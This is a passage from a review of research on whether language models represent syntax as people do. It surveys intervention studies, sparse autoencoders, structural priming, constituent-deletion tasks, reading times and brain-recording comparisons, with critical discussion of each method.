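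They also used a direction from GPT-2 to search 100,000 short passages from old books. Phrases like "crept up and stolen", where "and" links two steps of one event, were at one end of the direction, and lists such as "meat and bread" were at the other. They propose that the models, and perhaps people, represent two kinds of "and", only one of which allows a gap. Linguists have made similar proposals since the 1960s. The new evidence is about the models, and experiments would have to test whether the distinction also matters to people.

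### Models trained on a child's share of text

Pythia's training data contains far more words than a child hears. Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, asked whether a shared mechanism also develops from less text. They studied a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, trained on a corpus of about 100 million words, which is roughly what an English-speaking child has heard by the age of 12. The corpus includes speech to children, conversations, television subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles. They used copies of the model saved during training to follow its development.

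They used DAS on direct questions, which are common in speech to children, and on topicalization, which is almost absent from it. These are the average log odds-ratios at the end of the 100 million words, using the best layer for each test:

| Direction learned from | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalization |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalization | 7.82 | 9.79 |

Transfer between the constructions was substantial but weaker than the effects within each one. As in the larger models, it was stronger when the sentences matched in animacy. Desai and Nair had expected the common construction to transfer more readily to the rare one, but found the reverse. This difference disappeared when they examined copies of the model that had been trained further, so it may have been temporary.

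The effects emerged slowly. After about 10 million words, roughly what a child between two and five has heard, the log odds-ratio was only about 3. It passed 8 after about 50 million words. Children show some sensitivity to filler-gap dependencies at around 18 months, and understand restrictions on them between the ages of three and five. Desai and Nair conclude that learning from word sequences isn't enough, and that models of children's learning need built-in biases specific to language.

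Their results support the claim that this model learns more slowly than children, but don't show why. The input may matter, since children also hear intonation, see what people are talking about and take part in conversations. The network may matter too, since a different one might learn faster from the same text. The four comparisons also didn't include an unrelated construction as a control, so it is hard to say how much of the final effect DAS could have produced even if the model had no filler-gap mechanism.

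### Features that several languages share

Comparing languages is another test of abstraction. "Keys" and the French "clés" are different words, but both are plural. A model with a single representation of plural should use it in both languages.

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for such representations with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state x as a sum of directions:

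x = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + … + ε

Each v is a fixed direction, which researchers call a feature, and each f measures how strongly that feature is active. The vector b is a constant, and ε is the part of the state that the sum leaves out. Researchers train the decomposition to keep ε small and nearly all the f values at zero for any given word. The state at "keys" might then decompose into a plural feature, a feature for metal objects and a few others.

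The method is appealing because it needs no grammatical labels. It also addresses the problem that a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. Brinkmann and colleagues cite one neuron that was active for academic citations, web requests and Korean text. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the passages in which it is most active.

Brinkmann and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layers of two models with 8 billion parameters. One was Llama 3, whose training text was over 90% English, and the other was Aya, designed for 23 languages. For each grammatical concept, such as number, gender or tense, they trained a separate linear probe in every language that has it. They then estimated which features most influenced each probe and compared the top 32 across languages.

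Up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential for grammatical gender in all 15 languages that mark it. Chance can't explain this overlap, because the autoencoder had more than 22,000 features and two random sets of 32 would rarely share even one. Features that were active everywhere don't explain it either, since different concepts shared only 13.9% of their multilingual features on average. The similar results for Llama and Aya suggest that a model doesn't need a balanced mixture of languages to develop shared features.

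When Brinkmann and colleagues removed the features that mattered in at least two languages, the average accuracy of their probes on Llama fell to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it nearly as much, to 64%. Because these figures measure probes that the researchers trained themselves, they are evidence about how Llama encodes the concepts but do not show whether Llama uses them.

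A translation experiment gives more direct evidence about whether the model uses these features. The researchers fixed a single feature at an artificially high or low value while the model translated a sentence. This often changed the number, gender or tense of the translation, usually without changing its other properties. For some concepts, however, one feature wasn't enough. The researchers had to choose features by hand, adjust their values for particular languages and often push them far outside their normal range, which sometimes produced nonsense. Some features with a large effect on a probe also had little effect on what the model wrote.

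A more basic objection to sparse autoencoders is that they also produce interpretable features in models with random weights, as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports. Such a model has learned nothing about grammar, so a feature that looks meaningful isn't by itself evidence that training created it. The features can also change when researchers train a second autoencoder on the same data.

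This objection matters most for claims based on reading a feature's top passages. Even an untrained network represents different words differently, so an autoencoder could find a direction for certain words, and an observer could easily read a grammatical concept into them. It is harder to see how a network with random weights would give unrelated words for plural things in several languages the same direction. Repeating the overlap measurement on an untrained Llama would be a simple way to measure how much of the sharing comes from training.

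### Fifteen languages and their translations

In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) cite both problems with sparse autoencoders and use DAS instead. They studied fifteen languages, including Bulgarian, Farsi, Japanese and Galician, in four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. The models were mGPT and Tiny Aya, which are explicitly multilingual, and two small versions of Llama 3.2.

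They tested subject-verb agreement in 12 languages, the choice between words like "he" and "she" in 13, and filler-gap dependencies in 7. To test agreement, for example, they might learn a direction from English pairs like "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are", and then swap along the same direction in Italian. If the model then predicted "sono" (are) instead of "è" (is), the direction would control number in both languages.

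Transfer between languages was significantly stronger than in two controls, for all three phenomena and in all four models. One control used arbitrary next words, as Arora and colleagues had done. The other applied a direction for one phenomenon to sentences with another, such as an agreement direction to sentences with gaps.

Transfer was also stronger between languages with similar grammar. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues measured similarity with a database that describes each language's syntax, and they found this pattern at every position they tested. Language family predicted transfer less reliably. Languages that resembled many of the others tended to give and receive more transfer, but the amount of training text in a language predicted little, except for the choice of pronoun. These comparisons involved at most 13 languages, and the researchers call them suggestive. Kryvosheieva and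 colleagues studied 57 languages and found that structurally similar ones shared more of the units that respond to subject-verb agreement.

Similar languages also share vocabulary and spelling, so it is difficult to attribute the transfer to grammar. In this study, grammatical distance correlated with the number of related words and with the overlap between the tokens that the models use for each language, and there were too few languages to separate these influences. Shared tokens can't be the whole explanation, because transfer also occurred between languages with different scripts.

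DAS may also have found matches between translated words instead of grammar. The English and Italian test sentences used closely matched words, such as "man" and "men" in English and "uomo" and "uomini" in Italian. Earlier work had shown that multilingual models align words with their translations. Because of this alignment, a direction that separated "men" from "man" might work in Italian without representing plural subjects in general.

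Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues reply that if DAS had merely found translations, transfer wouldn't depend on grammatical similarity. This reply is weak because a model might also align words better between similar languages, especially when the words have a common origin.

Prompted by Kumon and Yanaka's criticism of DAS, they also tested new output words, replacing "is" and "are" with "has" and "have" and making similar changes in the other languages. For agreement, transfer remained significantly above the controls, so the direction wasn't tied to one pair of verbs. For gaps, transfer went the expected way, but at most positions it wasn't significantly better than the control with arbitrary words. The researchers attribute this to the smaller number of languages and to how they scaled the results.

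The new words appeared only in the output, and the nouns before them were still translations of one another. A stricter test would learn the direction from one set of nouns in English and apply it to nouns with unrelated meanings in Italian. If a direction learned from "men" and "teachers" also controlled the verb after "le chiavi" (the keys), translation could not explain the result. Until someone runs that test, the case for a shared mechanism across languages is reasonably good for number agreement and only tentative for filler-gap dependencies.

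## Comparing models with human sentence processing

A model could use one mechanism for many constructions and languages and still process sentences quite differently from people. Researchers need human data to compare the two. Shared errors and side effects are better evidence that a model processes sentences as people do than shared successes are, because any method that works will produce the successes. Similarly, two pupils who both get a long multiplication right may have used different methods, but if they make the same mistakes on the same problems, they probably used the same one.

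*Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (Johnsen, 2025) reports a typical case of models and humans both succeeding. GPT-4 and Llama 3 rated sentences from 1 to 5, including "Which organization did you donate money to because you believed in?", in which "which organization" fills two gaps. GPT-4 scored 100% on such sentences in English. But the study collected no human ratings, and instead compared GPT-4's ratings with expected values of 1 or 5. These expected values are sometimes unclear. For example, the paper lists the version ending "believed in it?" as ungrammatical in one place but says in another that it should generally count as well formed.

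Agreement errors allow a closer comparison. People make more of them when the attractor is in a prepositional phrase ("The editor of the history books") than when it is in a relative clause ("The editor who rejected the books"). *Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of the Processing of Syntactic Constraints* tested whether models make more human-like errors if they also learn to label each word with a detailed syntactic category. The extra training didn't help on this contrast or on one that separates distance in the string from distance in the syntactic tree. Models without the extra training already encoded about as much category information, and erasing it made word prediction worse in both kinds of model.

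Shared side effects can mislead too, because people's habits show up in what they write. Learning those habits helps a model predict text, whatever mechanism it uses. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) gives this reason for expecting models to follow patterns in human production. A shared side effect is therefore stronger evidence if the model couldn't have learned it directly from text.

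### Structural priming

English has two common ways to describe a transfer. "The boy threw the ball to the dog" has a prepositional object, and "The boy threw the dog the ball" has a double object. People who have just heard or produced one of these structures are more likely to use it again, even for a different event. Kathryn Bock reported this effect, called structural priming, in 1986. Since the two versions have almost the same words and meaning, psychologists take priming as evidence that people represent the structure itself. Priming is stronger when the second sentence repeats words from the first (the prime), which psychologists call the lexical boost. Rarer structures also tend to prime more strongly than common ones.

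Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen (2019), in *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations*, looked for a similar effect in 75 LSTMs. They continued training each model on 20 sentences with one structure, X, then measured how much the surprisal of 50 other sentences with structure Y had fallen:

A(Y | X) = surprisal of Y before training on X − surprisal of Y afterwards

They also corrected for the fact that surprisal had more room to fall in sentences where it started higher. The seven structures were five kinds of relative clause and two kinds of sentence with verbs joined by "and". The training and test sentences shared only function words and some modifiers.

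Training on any of the seven structures lowered surprisal more on new sentences with that structure than on sentences with a different one. Training on one kind of relative clause also lowered surprisal more on other kinds than on sentences with joined verbs. Prasad and colleagues suggested that the models track whether a sentence contains a gap, since no single word marks all five kinds of relative clause. But models that tracked such abstract properties better weren't measurably better at verb agreement.

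A year later, Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, reproduced much of the result with two baselines that don't rely on syntax. The first was an n-gram model, which predicts each word from at most the three before it. It can learn that "that the" is common in object relative clauses ("the cake that the baker baked"), but it can't represent a syntax tree. For the second, they further trained the original study's LSTMs on sentences with the words in random order, so only the choice of words could help when the models were tested on normal sentences.

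| Model | Same structure helps more than a different one | Relative clauses help other relative clauses more | Joined verbs help other joined verbs more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LSTMs | 7 of 7 structures | Yes | Yes |
| N-gram model | 6 of 7 | No significant difference | Yes |
| LSTMs given scrambled sentences | 6 of 7 | Yes | No, the reverse |

The baselines' effects were smaller than the original ones, and neither baseline reproduced the whole pattern. Kodner and Gupta think the LSTMs combined word order with word choice, but they didn't test a model that had both cues and no syntax. Their result leaves open whether the LSTMs represented syntax, but it shows that the original test was too easy, because it counted a difference of any size in the right direction as a success.

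Later studies usually keep the model's weights fixed and put the prime in the text before the target sentence. They compare the target's log probability after a prime with the same structure to its log probability after a prime with the alternative structure. *Structural Persistence in Language Models* (2021) found some priming in most of the models it tested, for most constructions, when prime and target had little vocabulary or meaning in common. Priming was much stronger when they shared words. The 2024 study found that rarer primes had stronger effects in large models, depending on the verb, much as in people.

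*Patterns of Priming in Production* (Pucci, Li and Sinclair, 2026) came closer to Bock's experiments by having models finish sentences. Seven base models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters received a prime such as "The woman gave the book to the man" and then the start of an unrelated sentence, such as "The lawyer saved the". In every model, each structure was more common after a matching prime than after no prime or a prime with neither structure. Each was also more common than after a prime with the alternative structure. About 70% of the completions were longer than the prime, so the models weren't just copying its sequence of parts of speech.

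Repeating a noun from the prime generally strengthened the effect, as expected from the lexical boost. But repetition also made the two sentences a more coherent story, and the experiment can't separate these causes. The evidence on whether rarer structures are primed more strongly is mixed. Models produced double objects less often to begin with, and priming increased them by a larger proportion, but prepositional objects gained more in absolute terms. A classifier labelled most of the completions, and for one model, human annotators agreed with only half of its prepositional-object labels, so the exact rates are less reliable than the overall pattern.

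Pucci and colleagues didn't test people on the same sentences. They cite a 2026 study by Sinclair and others, which found that models predict human priming less well when prime and target share function words. Models may therefore respond to repeated words more than people do, so an effect that looks like the lexical boost could have a different cause.

Testing for priming between languages reduces the role of repeated words. *Structural Priming Demonstrates Abstract Grammatical Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2023) found priming in most of its crosslingual experiments on models and in all of its experiments within one language. *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models* (2025) trained small bilingual models and found that priming was less robust between less similar languages. This fits the pattern of transfer found by intervening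 inside multilingual models.

The crosslingual results are the best evidence here that models represent structure separately from words, but they are weaker evidence that models process sentences as people do. Priming also occurs in written text, so a model that predicts text well should assign higher probability to structures that have recently appeared. One influential theory attributes human priming to learning from each sentence, but the models in the later studies don't change their weights while processing text.

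### Deleting words after one example

A model is less likely to have learned a strange new task from its training text. Liu, Xiang and Ding (2024), in *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation*, told people and ChatGPT that John, who has a special way of speaking, would say "She had" for "She had an idea". They then asked what he would say for "We put some orders together".

The instructions never mentioned deleting words or constituents, and many rules fit the single example. Given "We put some orders together", someone might delete the last two words and answer "We put some", but "orders together" isn't a constituent. Someone who answers "We put together" has deleted "some orders", which is a constituent.

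On simple sentences with the same structure in both languages, people deleted a whole constituent in 97% of the Chinese tests and 93% of the English ones, although English was their second language. ChatGPT (a version of GPT-3.5 from 2023) did so in 87% of the English tests but only 43% of the Chinese ones. All four rates were well above what random deletions would produce. On newspaper sentences, GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1 and Llama 3 gave results generally similar to ChatGPT's.

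People were less consistent on newspaper sentences. According to the *Peer Review File* for the version published in 2025, participants in one experiment deleted several words that didn't form a constituent in 7.3% of trials. In a further 17.2% of trials, they added words, reordered them or repeated the sentence instead of deleting anything.

The choice between constituents is more revealing than the overall rate. Suppose the example deletes a noun phrase directly inside a verb phrase, and the new sentence has "for the future" after its verb. The example is consistent with deleting the noun phrase, "the future", or deleting whatever is directly inside the verb phrase, "for the future". People and ChatGPT both preferred to delete the larger phrase in English and the noun phrase in Chinese, even when the Chinese sentences had the same structure and word order as the English ones. Chinese speakers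 switched preference when they did the task in English. Neither choice is more correct, so the shared preferences are evidence of likeness.

The supplement to the published version, *Active use of latent tree-structured sentence representation*, tested simpler explanations by comparing several properties of the deleted words. Whether the words formed a constituent distinguished real answers from random deletions better than their number or position did, although for ChatGPT in Chinese, measures based on dependency trees did as well as constituency. The researchers also trained a GPT-2 network from scratch on the task, giving it only word vectors and positions. It was no better than chance after one example, and needed about 100 examples to match ChatGPT and at least 500 to match people. It also tended to delete the noun phrase in both languages.

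These comparisons don't exclude every alternative to a tree. In Language Log's *Latent trees*, the linguist Mark Liberman points out that simple counts of neighbouring words already reveal many constituents. In a large collection of medical text, "sickle cell" occurs 10,561 times and "cell anemia" 2,422 times, which correctly suggests that "sickle cell anemia" is "sickle cell" plus "anemia". Similarly, "bile duct" occurs 22,366 times and "rat bile" 203 times, so "rat bile duct" is "rat" plus "bile duct". A model could therefore usually delete a constituent by choosing the words that most often occur together. The untrained GPT-2 network's failure isn't evidence against this explanation, because the network had not been trained on ordinary text, from which it could have learned such counts.

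Some of the results support it. When the verb and preposition often occur together, as in "look at", people and ChatGPT were more likely to keep them together and delete only the noun phrase. The correlation between this preference and the strength of the pairing was 0.44 for people and 0.56 for ChatGPT. People and ChatGPT share this preference too, but a tree that ignores particular words wouldn't predict it.

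Familiar word pairs should be less useful in nonsense sentences such as "The obvious summer lies on the retrieval." ChatGPT still deleted constituents from these sentences more often than chance, though it often refused to answer. One reviewer thought the drop in how often it deleted constituents was too large to support a mainly syntactic explanation. Refusals account for at least part of that drop, so the result is hard to interpret.

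Liu and colleagues also inferred a tree for each sentence from the deletions. Suppose that for "John found the cat", different examples lead to 530 deletions of "the cat", 440 of "found the cat" and 30 of "John found". A tree that groups "found the cat" accounts for 970 of the 1,000 deletions, while one that groups "John found" accounts for 560. For both people and ChatGPT, the best trees accounted for about 80% of the deletions and resembled linguists' trees more than chance would predict. This is good evidence that both tend to group words in similar ways, but weaker evidence that either uses one nested tree, because the method always builds a tree, and a separate choice on each trial could produce the same counts.

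The wording of the instructions also affected ChatGPT's answers more than people's, which changed little. When the prompt attributed the odd speech to a man who had had a stroke, ChatGPT sometimes added "uh" and "um".

### Garden-path sentences

Ordinary text doesn't record how long anyone took to read it, so reading times are another side effect that models can't simply copy. In a garden-path sentence such as "When the dog scratched the vet ran away", people tend to read "the vet" as the object of "scratched". They slow down at "ran", which shows that "the vet" must be the subject of a new clause. People don't always fully correct their first reading. After reading "While Anna dressed the baby spat up on the bed", many still say that Anna dressed the baby.

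In *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022) asked whether models build a partial parse as they process a sentence. They trained probes to recover the unfinished structure that a word-by-word parser would hold in memory. The probes predicted which continuation a model preferred after an ambiguous beginning, and using them to edit the hidden states changed that preference. This suggests that the models use information about the partial parse to predict the next word.

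*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2025) used sparse autoencoders to study which readings of an ambiguous sentence a model keeps. Most of the active features favoured one reading, but some favoured the other, so the models seem to weigh both at once. Many of the important features were syntactic, while others reflected shortcuts unrelated to syntax. When the models answered questions about the sentence afterwards, they didn't reuse the features that had guided their predictions. The study therefore gives little evidence that models revise their first reading and then rely on the revision.

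Psychologists disagree about whether people hold one parse or several, so this result alone can't settle how human-like the models are. Reading times allow a more direct test. If people slow down only because a word is unexpected, we can predict the size of the slowdown from surprisal:

predicted slowdown = time per unit of surprisal × (surprisal in the ambiguous sentence − surprisal in a clear version)

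For example, if each extra bit of surprisal adds 4 milliseconds to reading time and "ran" is 5 bits more surprising without a comma after "scratched", readers should spend 20 milliseconds longer on that word.

In *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation difficulty*, Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024) compared language model surprisal with reading times from 2,000 people. They used ordinary sentences from the same experiment to estimate how much reading time each unit of surprisal adds. Surprisal from an LSTM and from GPT-2 predicted far smaller slowdowns than readers showed. It also failed to predict which constructions were harder than others, and only partly explained the differences between individual sentences.

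Both models are old, but larger ones may not match people better. Oh and Schuler reported in 2023 that surprisal from larger transformers generally fits human reading times less well. People may do extra work to revise a parse, which surprisal doesn't measure. They may also commit to one reading more firmly than models do. If a model gives some probability to the correct reading of "the vet", then "ran" will have lower surprisal. In either case, a model's surprisal can rise at the same words that people find difficult without the model going through the same steps as people.

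Sentences with distant gaps are another example. People read the verb before a gap faster if the filler has crossed a clause boundary ("who the consultant claimed that the new proposal had pleased") than if it has crossed a long noun phrase ("who the consultant's claim about the new proposal had pleased"). Some linguists explain this by proposing that the filler stops at the clause boundary on its way to the gap. *Successive-cyclic movement in humans and neural language models* found no such advantage in three models and concluded that they rely on shallow cues. But the stop may help people by refreshing their memory of the filler. A transformer can attend directly to any earlier word, so it may represent the same dependency without the stop.

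## Comparing models with human similarity judgments and brain recordings

Reading times show where people find a sentence difficult, but not which sentences they treat as similar once they have understood them. To measure this, researchers ask people to rate the similarity of pairs of sentences, or record their brain activity while they read. They then check whether sentences that people rate as similar, or that produce similar brain activity, also have similar hidden states in the model. This tests only similarity structure, one of the five respects in which a model could be human-like.

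### Three sentences about a chase

Take the sentences "The dog chased the cat", "The cat chased the dog" and "The cat was chased by the dog". Each pair of them shares exactly one of three properties:

| Pair | Who chases | Order of the nouns | Active or passive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog chased the cat / The cat chased the dog | Different | Different | Same |
| The dog chased the cat / The cat was chased by the dog | Same | Different | Different |
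| The cat chased the dog / The cat was chased by the dog | Different | Same | Different |

Suppose readers and language models judge which two of these sentences are most similar: "The dog chased the cat", "The cat was chased by the dog" and "The cat chased the dog". A reader who tracks who did what should pair the first two, because both describe the same event. A system that tracks only the order of the nouns would pair the second and third, which both begin with "The cat". A system that tracks only whether a sentence is active or passive would pair the first and third, and so would one that only counts words.

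Representational similarity analysis (RSA) turns this comparison into a number. For hidden states, researchers often measure the similarity of two sentences by the cosine,

similarity = (h₁ · h₂) / (|h₁| |h₂|)

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. They then correlate one system's list of similarities with the other's, usually by rank. Suppose the reader rates the three pairs 30, 90 and 20 out of 100, in the order of the table, and the word-order system gives them cosines of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9. One ranking is the exact reverse of the other, so the rank correlation is −1. Negative correlations can therefore occur even when both systems process the sentences in a perfectly orderly way.

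### Who did what to whom

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran a very similar test in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* They wrote 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author". Each had a passive version with the same meaning ("The author was saved by the lawyer") and a reversed version with the same structure ("The author saved the lawyer"). They compared the hidden states that these sentences produced in each of four models: BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, which has 8 billion parameters. They took the state at the final full stop, except in BERT, where they used a marker at the start of the input that can gather information from the whole sentence. They also asked 120 people to rate how similar pairs of these sentences were.

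In all four models, the original sentence was more similar to the reversed version than to the passive one, but people rated the passive version as more similar. They found the reversed version no closer to the original than "The attorney was rescued by the writer", which changes the words, the structure and the roles. Shared words also strongly affected the models, since the reversed sentence was closer to the original than "The attorney rescued the writer" was.

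Denning and colleagues acknowledge that the two measurements aren't equivalent. People answered an explicit question about similarity, while the models had mainly learned to predict words. The passive version also adds "was" and "by" and moves both nouns. The experiment shows that roles have little influence on the overall similarity of these hidden states, but a small part of each state might still encode roles.

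Denning and colleagues looked for such a part in a second experiment. They wrote 1,200 sentences about giving, in twelve structures, such as "The man gave the woman the milk" and "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". They trained a linear classifier on ten of the structures to tell whether two sentences assigned the same roles to the two people, then tested it on the remaining two structures.

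Accuracy from hidden states was mostly below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best layer, the fifth in GPT-2, averaged between 59% and 67%, but its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which structures the researchers held out. For comparison, about 70% of people rated pairs with matching roles as more similar than pairs with reversed roles.

Attention heads did better, with a classifier reaching 79% accuracy using the attention weights between the verb and the nouns from one head in layer 11 of BERT. This accuracy hardly depended on how much the two structures differed. At this head, the verb attended more to the giver than to the recipient in most of the structures, whether the giver was the grammatical subject or came after "by".

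Some of the gap between heads and hidden states may come from the method. The hidden-state classifier received the difference between two sentences' states. Suppose one direction encodes the roles, with a value of 1 if the man gives and −1 if the woman does. The difference along that direction is 0 when the roles match and 2 or −2 when they don't, depending on which sentence comes first. A linear classifier has a single threshold, so it can't separate 0 from both 2 and −2. It could therefore fail even if the states encode the roles perfectly.

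The classifier for attention heads faced a similar difficulty and still reached 79%, so the difficulty may not explain the whole gap. But that classifier received separate weights for each pair of words, while the hidden states came from a single position. A probe that simply predicts which noun is the giver would be a fairer test of the hidden states. The study also didn't intervene on the attention heads, so it doesn't show whether BERT uses the roles they carry.

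### Swapped roles in a brain scanner

Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025), in *When word order matters*, compared models with brain activity instead, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of brain cells after a few seconds, in small cubes of tissue called voxels. The study used a scanner with an unusually strong 7-tesla magnet and analysed data from 30 people who read 108 sentences up to four times each.

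The 108 sentences came in six sets of 18, and the sentences within a set used largely the same words. One set was based on "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some variants added a time or a place but kept most of the meaning. Others, such as "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment", changed the meaning by swapping the roles of the same words. The sentences make 5,778 pairs, of which 918 are within a set.

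Fodor and colleagues compared four ways of representing a sentence. The simplest averages fixed vectors for its words and ignores their order. The second is the sentence vector from a transformer, and they averaged the results of five such models. The third is a graph of the relations between the things mentioned. The fourth, a role model, sorts the words into roles such as agent, patient and location, then compares agent with agent, patient with patient and so on. The table gives average correlations for the 918 pairs, both with activity in the brain's language areas and with similarity ratings from 502 other people:

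| Representation | Brain activity | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph of relations | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Role model | 0.070 | 0.698 |

The averaged word vectors have a negative correlation for the same reason as the word-order system in the example. They represent swapped sentences as nearly identical, while the readers' brain activity tended to differ more between swapped sentences than between sentences with an added phrase. Transformers had the same problem in a milder form. Fodor and colleagues predicted how the word vectors, transformers and role model would rank before collecting the data, so they are less likely to have picked a favourable comparison afterwards.

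Still, the best correlation, 0.070, accounts for only about half of one per cent of the variation in the brain similarities, although noise in fMRI recordings keeps all such figures low. More surprisingly, the human ratings had almost no correlation with the brain activity. The raters compared sentences side by side, while the people in the scanner read them one at a time, so the different tasks may explain part of the mismatch. But "similar for people" has at least two meanings here, and transformers match the ratings fairly well but the brain activity badly.

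The published reviews of *When word order matters* raise further reservations. Across all 5,778 pairs, which differ in words as well as structure, a transformer matched the brain activity best. Its representation came from an early layer of Llama 3, and Fodor and colleagues think such layers mostly reflect sentence length and appearance. People read the sentences on a screen, so sentences that look alike produce similar activity in visual areas, which can affect the comparison with language areas. When the researchers controlled for similarity in the visual cortex, the transformers' correlations fell sharply and the role model's fell less. But the graph model's correlation on the controlled pairs was highest in the visual cortex.

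The results depend on the similarity measure as well as the representation. A different way of comparing the same graphs gave much lower correlations with the brain recordings. One reviewer suggested analysing the swapped pairs separately, since they best control for the words. Fodor and colleagues declined because this would leave fewer pairs and remove the comparison between different kinds of change.

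Another limitation is that all the sentences were active, so swapping the roles also changed the order of the nouns. A model that recorded only which noun came first, second and third might have matched the brain activity as well as the model based on roles did. Passive sentences, like "The cat was chased by the dog" in the example, would distinguish the effect of roles from that of noun order.

The study is also weak evidence for syntax trees in the brain. Models based only on constituent structure had low correlations with brain activity, apparently because they encoded little about which words filled which positions in the tree. The results don't show that transformers lack information about roles, because the role model used GPT-4, itself a transformer, to label them. The mismatch is in how transformers arrange their sentence vectors. When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly to rate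 the similarity of sentences, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838 on the controlled pairs, higher than for any other method.

### Predicting brain responses from hidden states

Most comparisons between language models and brains use an encoding model instead of RSA. An encoding model predicts the response of a voxel to a sentence from the sentence's hidden state h:

predicted response = w · h + b

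For each voxel, researchers fit the weights w and the constant b on some of the sentences. They then predict the responses to the remaining sentences and correlate the predictions with the recordings. The average correlation is the model's brain score.

*Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* (Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) used this method with the largest GPT-2 and recordings from ten people who read up to 627 sentences. Each hidden state has 1,600 numbers, so the regression fits 1,600 weights per voxel from at most about 300 sentences. With more weights than sentences, it can match the training responses exactly, so only its accuracy on new sentences is informative.

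On the original sentences, GPT-2 scored 0.35. When the researchers estimated how well the brain responses of other people could predict the same voxels, they got 0.32. By this measure, the model does about as well as possible. To find out why, Kauf and colleagues altered the test sentences before giving them to GPT-2, while the brain responses still came from people reading the intact versions:

| What GPT-2 received | Brain score | Fall from 0.35 |
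|---|---|---|
| One pair of neighbouring words swapped | 0.32 | 8% |
| All the words in reverse order | 0.27 | 24% |
| A paraphrase | 0.31 | 11% |
| Only the content words | 0.28 | 20% |
| Only the nouns | 0.21 | 42% |
| Only function words, such as "in" and "that" | 0.06 | 83% |
| Another sentence on the same topic | 0.11 | 68% |
| A random sentence | 0.01 | 98% |

GPT-2's states for a reversed sentence still predicted the brain responses fairly well. Reversing the words should have ruined the match if it depended mainly on sentence structure. The states for the function words alone predicted the responses hardly better than those for a random list of words. Kauf and colleagues conclude that word meanings rather than syntax account for most of the match. The overall pattern was similar when they also fitted the regression on altered sentences, so the unfamiliarity of the altered input can't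 explain it.

The sentences limit this conclusion, because the words in natural text usually indicate who did what. A sentence about beekeepers, plants and conserving has one obvious interpretation in any order, so information about structure adds little to the regression. That information is needed to distinguish "The dog chased the cat" from "The cat chased the dog", but few texts contain such pairs. The losses from reordering were also reliable, which suggests that word order contributes something.

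The finding also doesn't mean that the brain ignores syntax. Kauf's doctoral thesis from the same year, *The Relationship between Linguistic Representations in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, reports separate fMRI evidence that people generally rely on syntactic processing to understand language. The brain's language areas may process structure that GPT-2 also encodes, even if that structure is not why the prediction succeeds.

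### Simpler explanations of a high score

Several critics think that brain scores reflect even simpler properties than word meaning. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) argue against relying too heavily on these scores in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* Fodor and colleagues review studies that support this view, including some in which even transformers with random weights achieved high correlations. One analysis with tighter controls found that fixed word vectors and the rate at which words arrived accounted for most of what transformers could predict.

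The way researchers split sentences into training and test sets can also raise the score. The sentences in Kauf and colleagues' data came from passages of three or four sentences, but the researchers held out individual sentences rather than whole passages. For more than half of the test sentences, all the other sentences from the passage were in the training data. The regression could therefore learn roughly how a person's brain responds to a passage about beekeeping, for example, and use this to predict the response to the held-out sentence. People also read each passage's sentences in succession, so slow changes in the scanner signal or in their attention could make the responses similar regardless of what the sentences meant.

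Kauf and colleagues' own test of the passage effect is hard to interpret for the same reason. Replacing a test sentence with another from its passage lowered the score by only 13%, but 54% of the sentences had no replacement and were left unchanged. The main pattern held when the researchers split the data in half, which left only 17% of the sentences unchanged.

*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) defends the correspondence, arguing that it is specific to human language. This specificity would count against explanations that apply equally to networks with random weights. It wouldn't count against an explanation based on word meaning, because a model trained on human language learns what words mean as well as how they combine.

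*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) recorded brain activity in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English or French. Transformers predicted activity in a wide network of brain areas in all three languages, which makes it unlikely that the match is an accident of one dataset. But the accuracy of these predictions did not vary from layer to layer as one would expect if the match came from predicting words or compressing information. The study concludes that the match is more robust than researchers had thought but less informative about shared mechanisms.

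### What a linear prediction leaves out

A model can get a good brain score even if its representations are structured very differently from the brain's, because the regression can ignore any part of the hidden state that doesn't help it predict the recordings. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is 1 for sentences about animals and 0 for others. The second is 1 if the noun that comes first alphabetically is the agent and −1 if it isn't. "The cat chased the dog" is then (1, 1), and "The dog chased the cat" is (1, −1). If a voxel's response is 2 for any sentence about animals and 0 for any other, the weights (2, 0) predict it perfectly, even though the model distinguishes the two sentences and the voxel doesn't.

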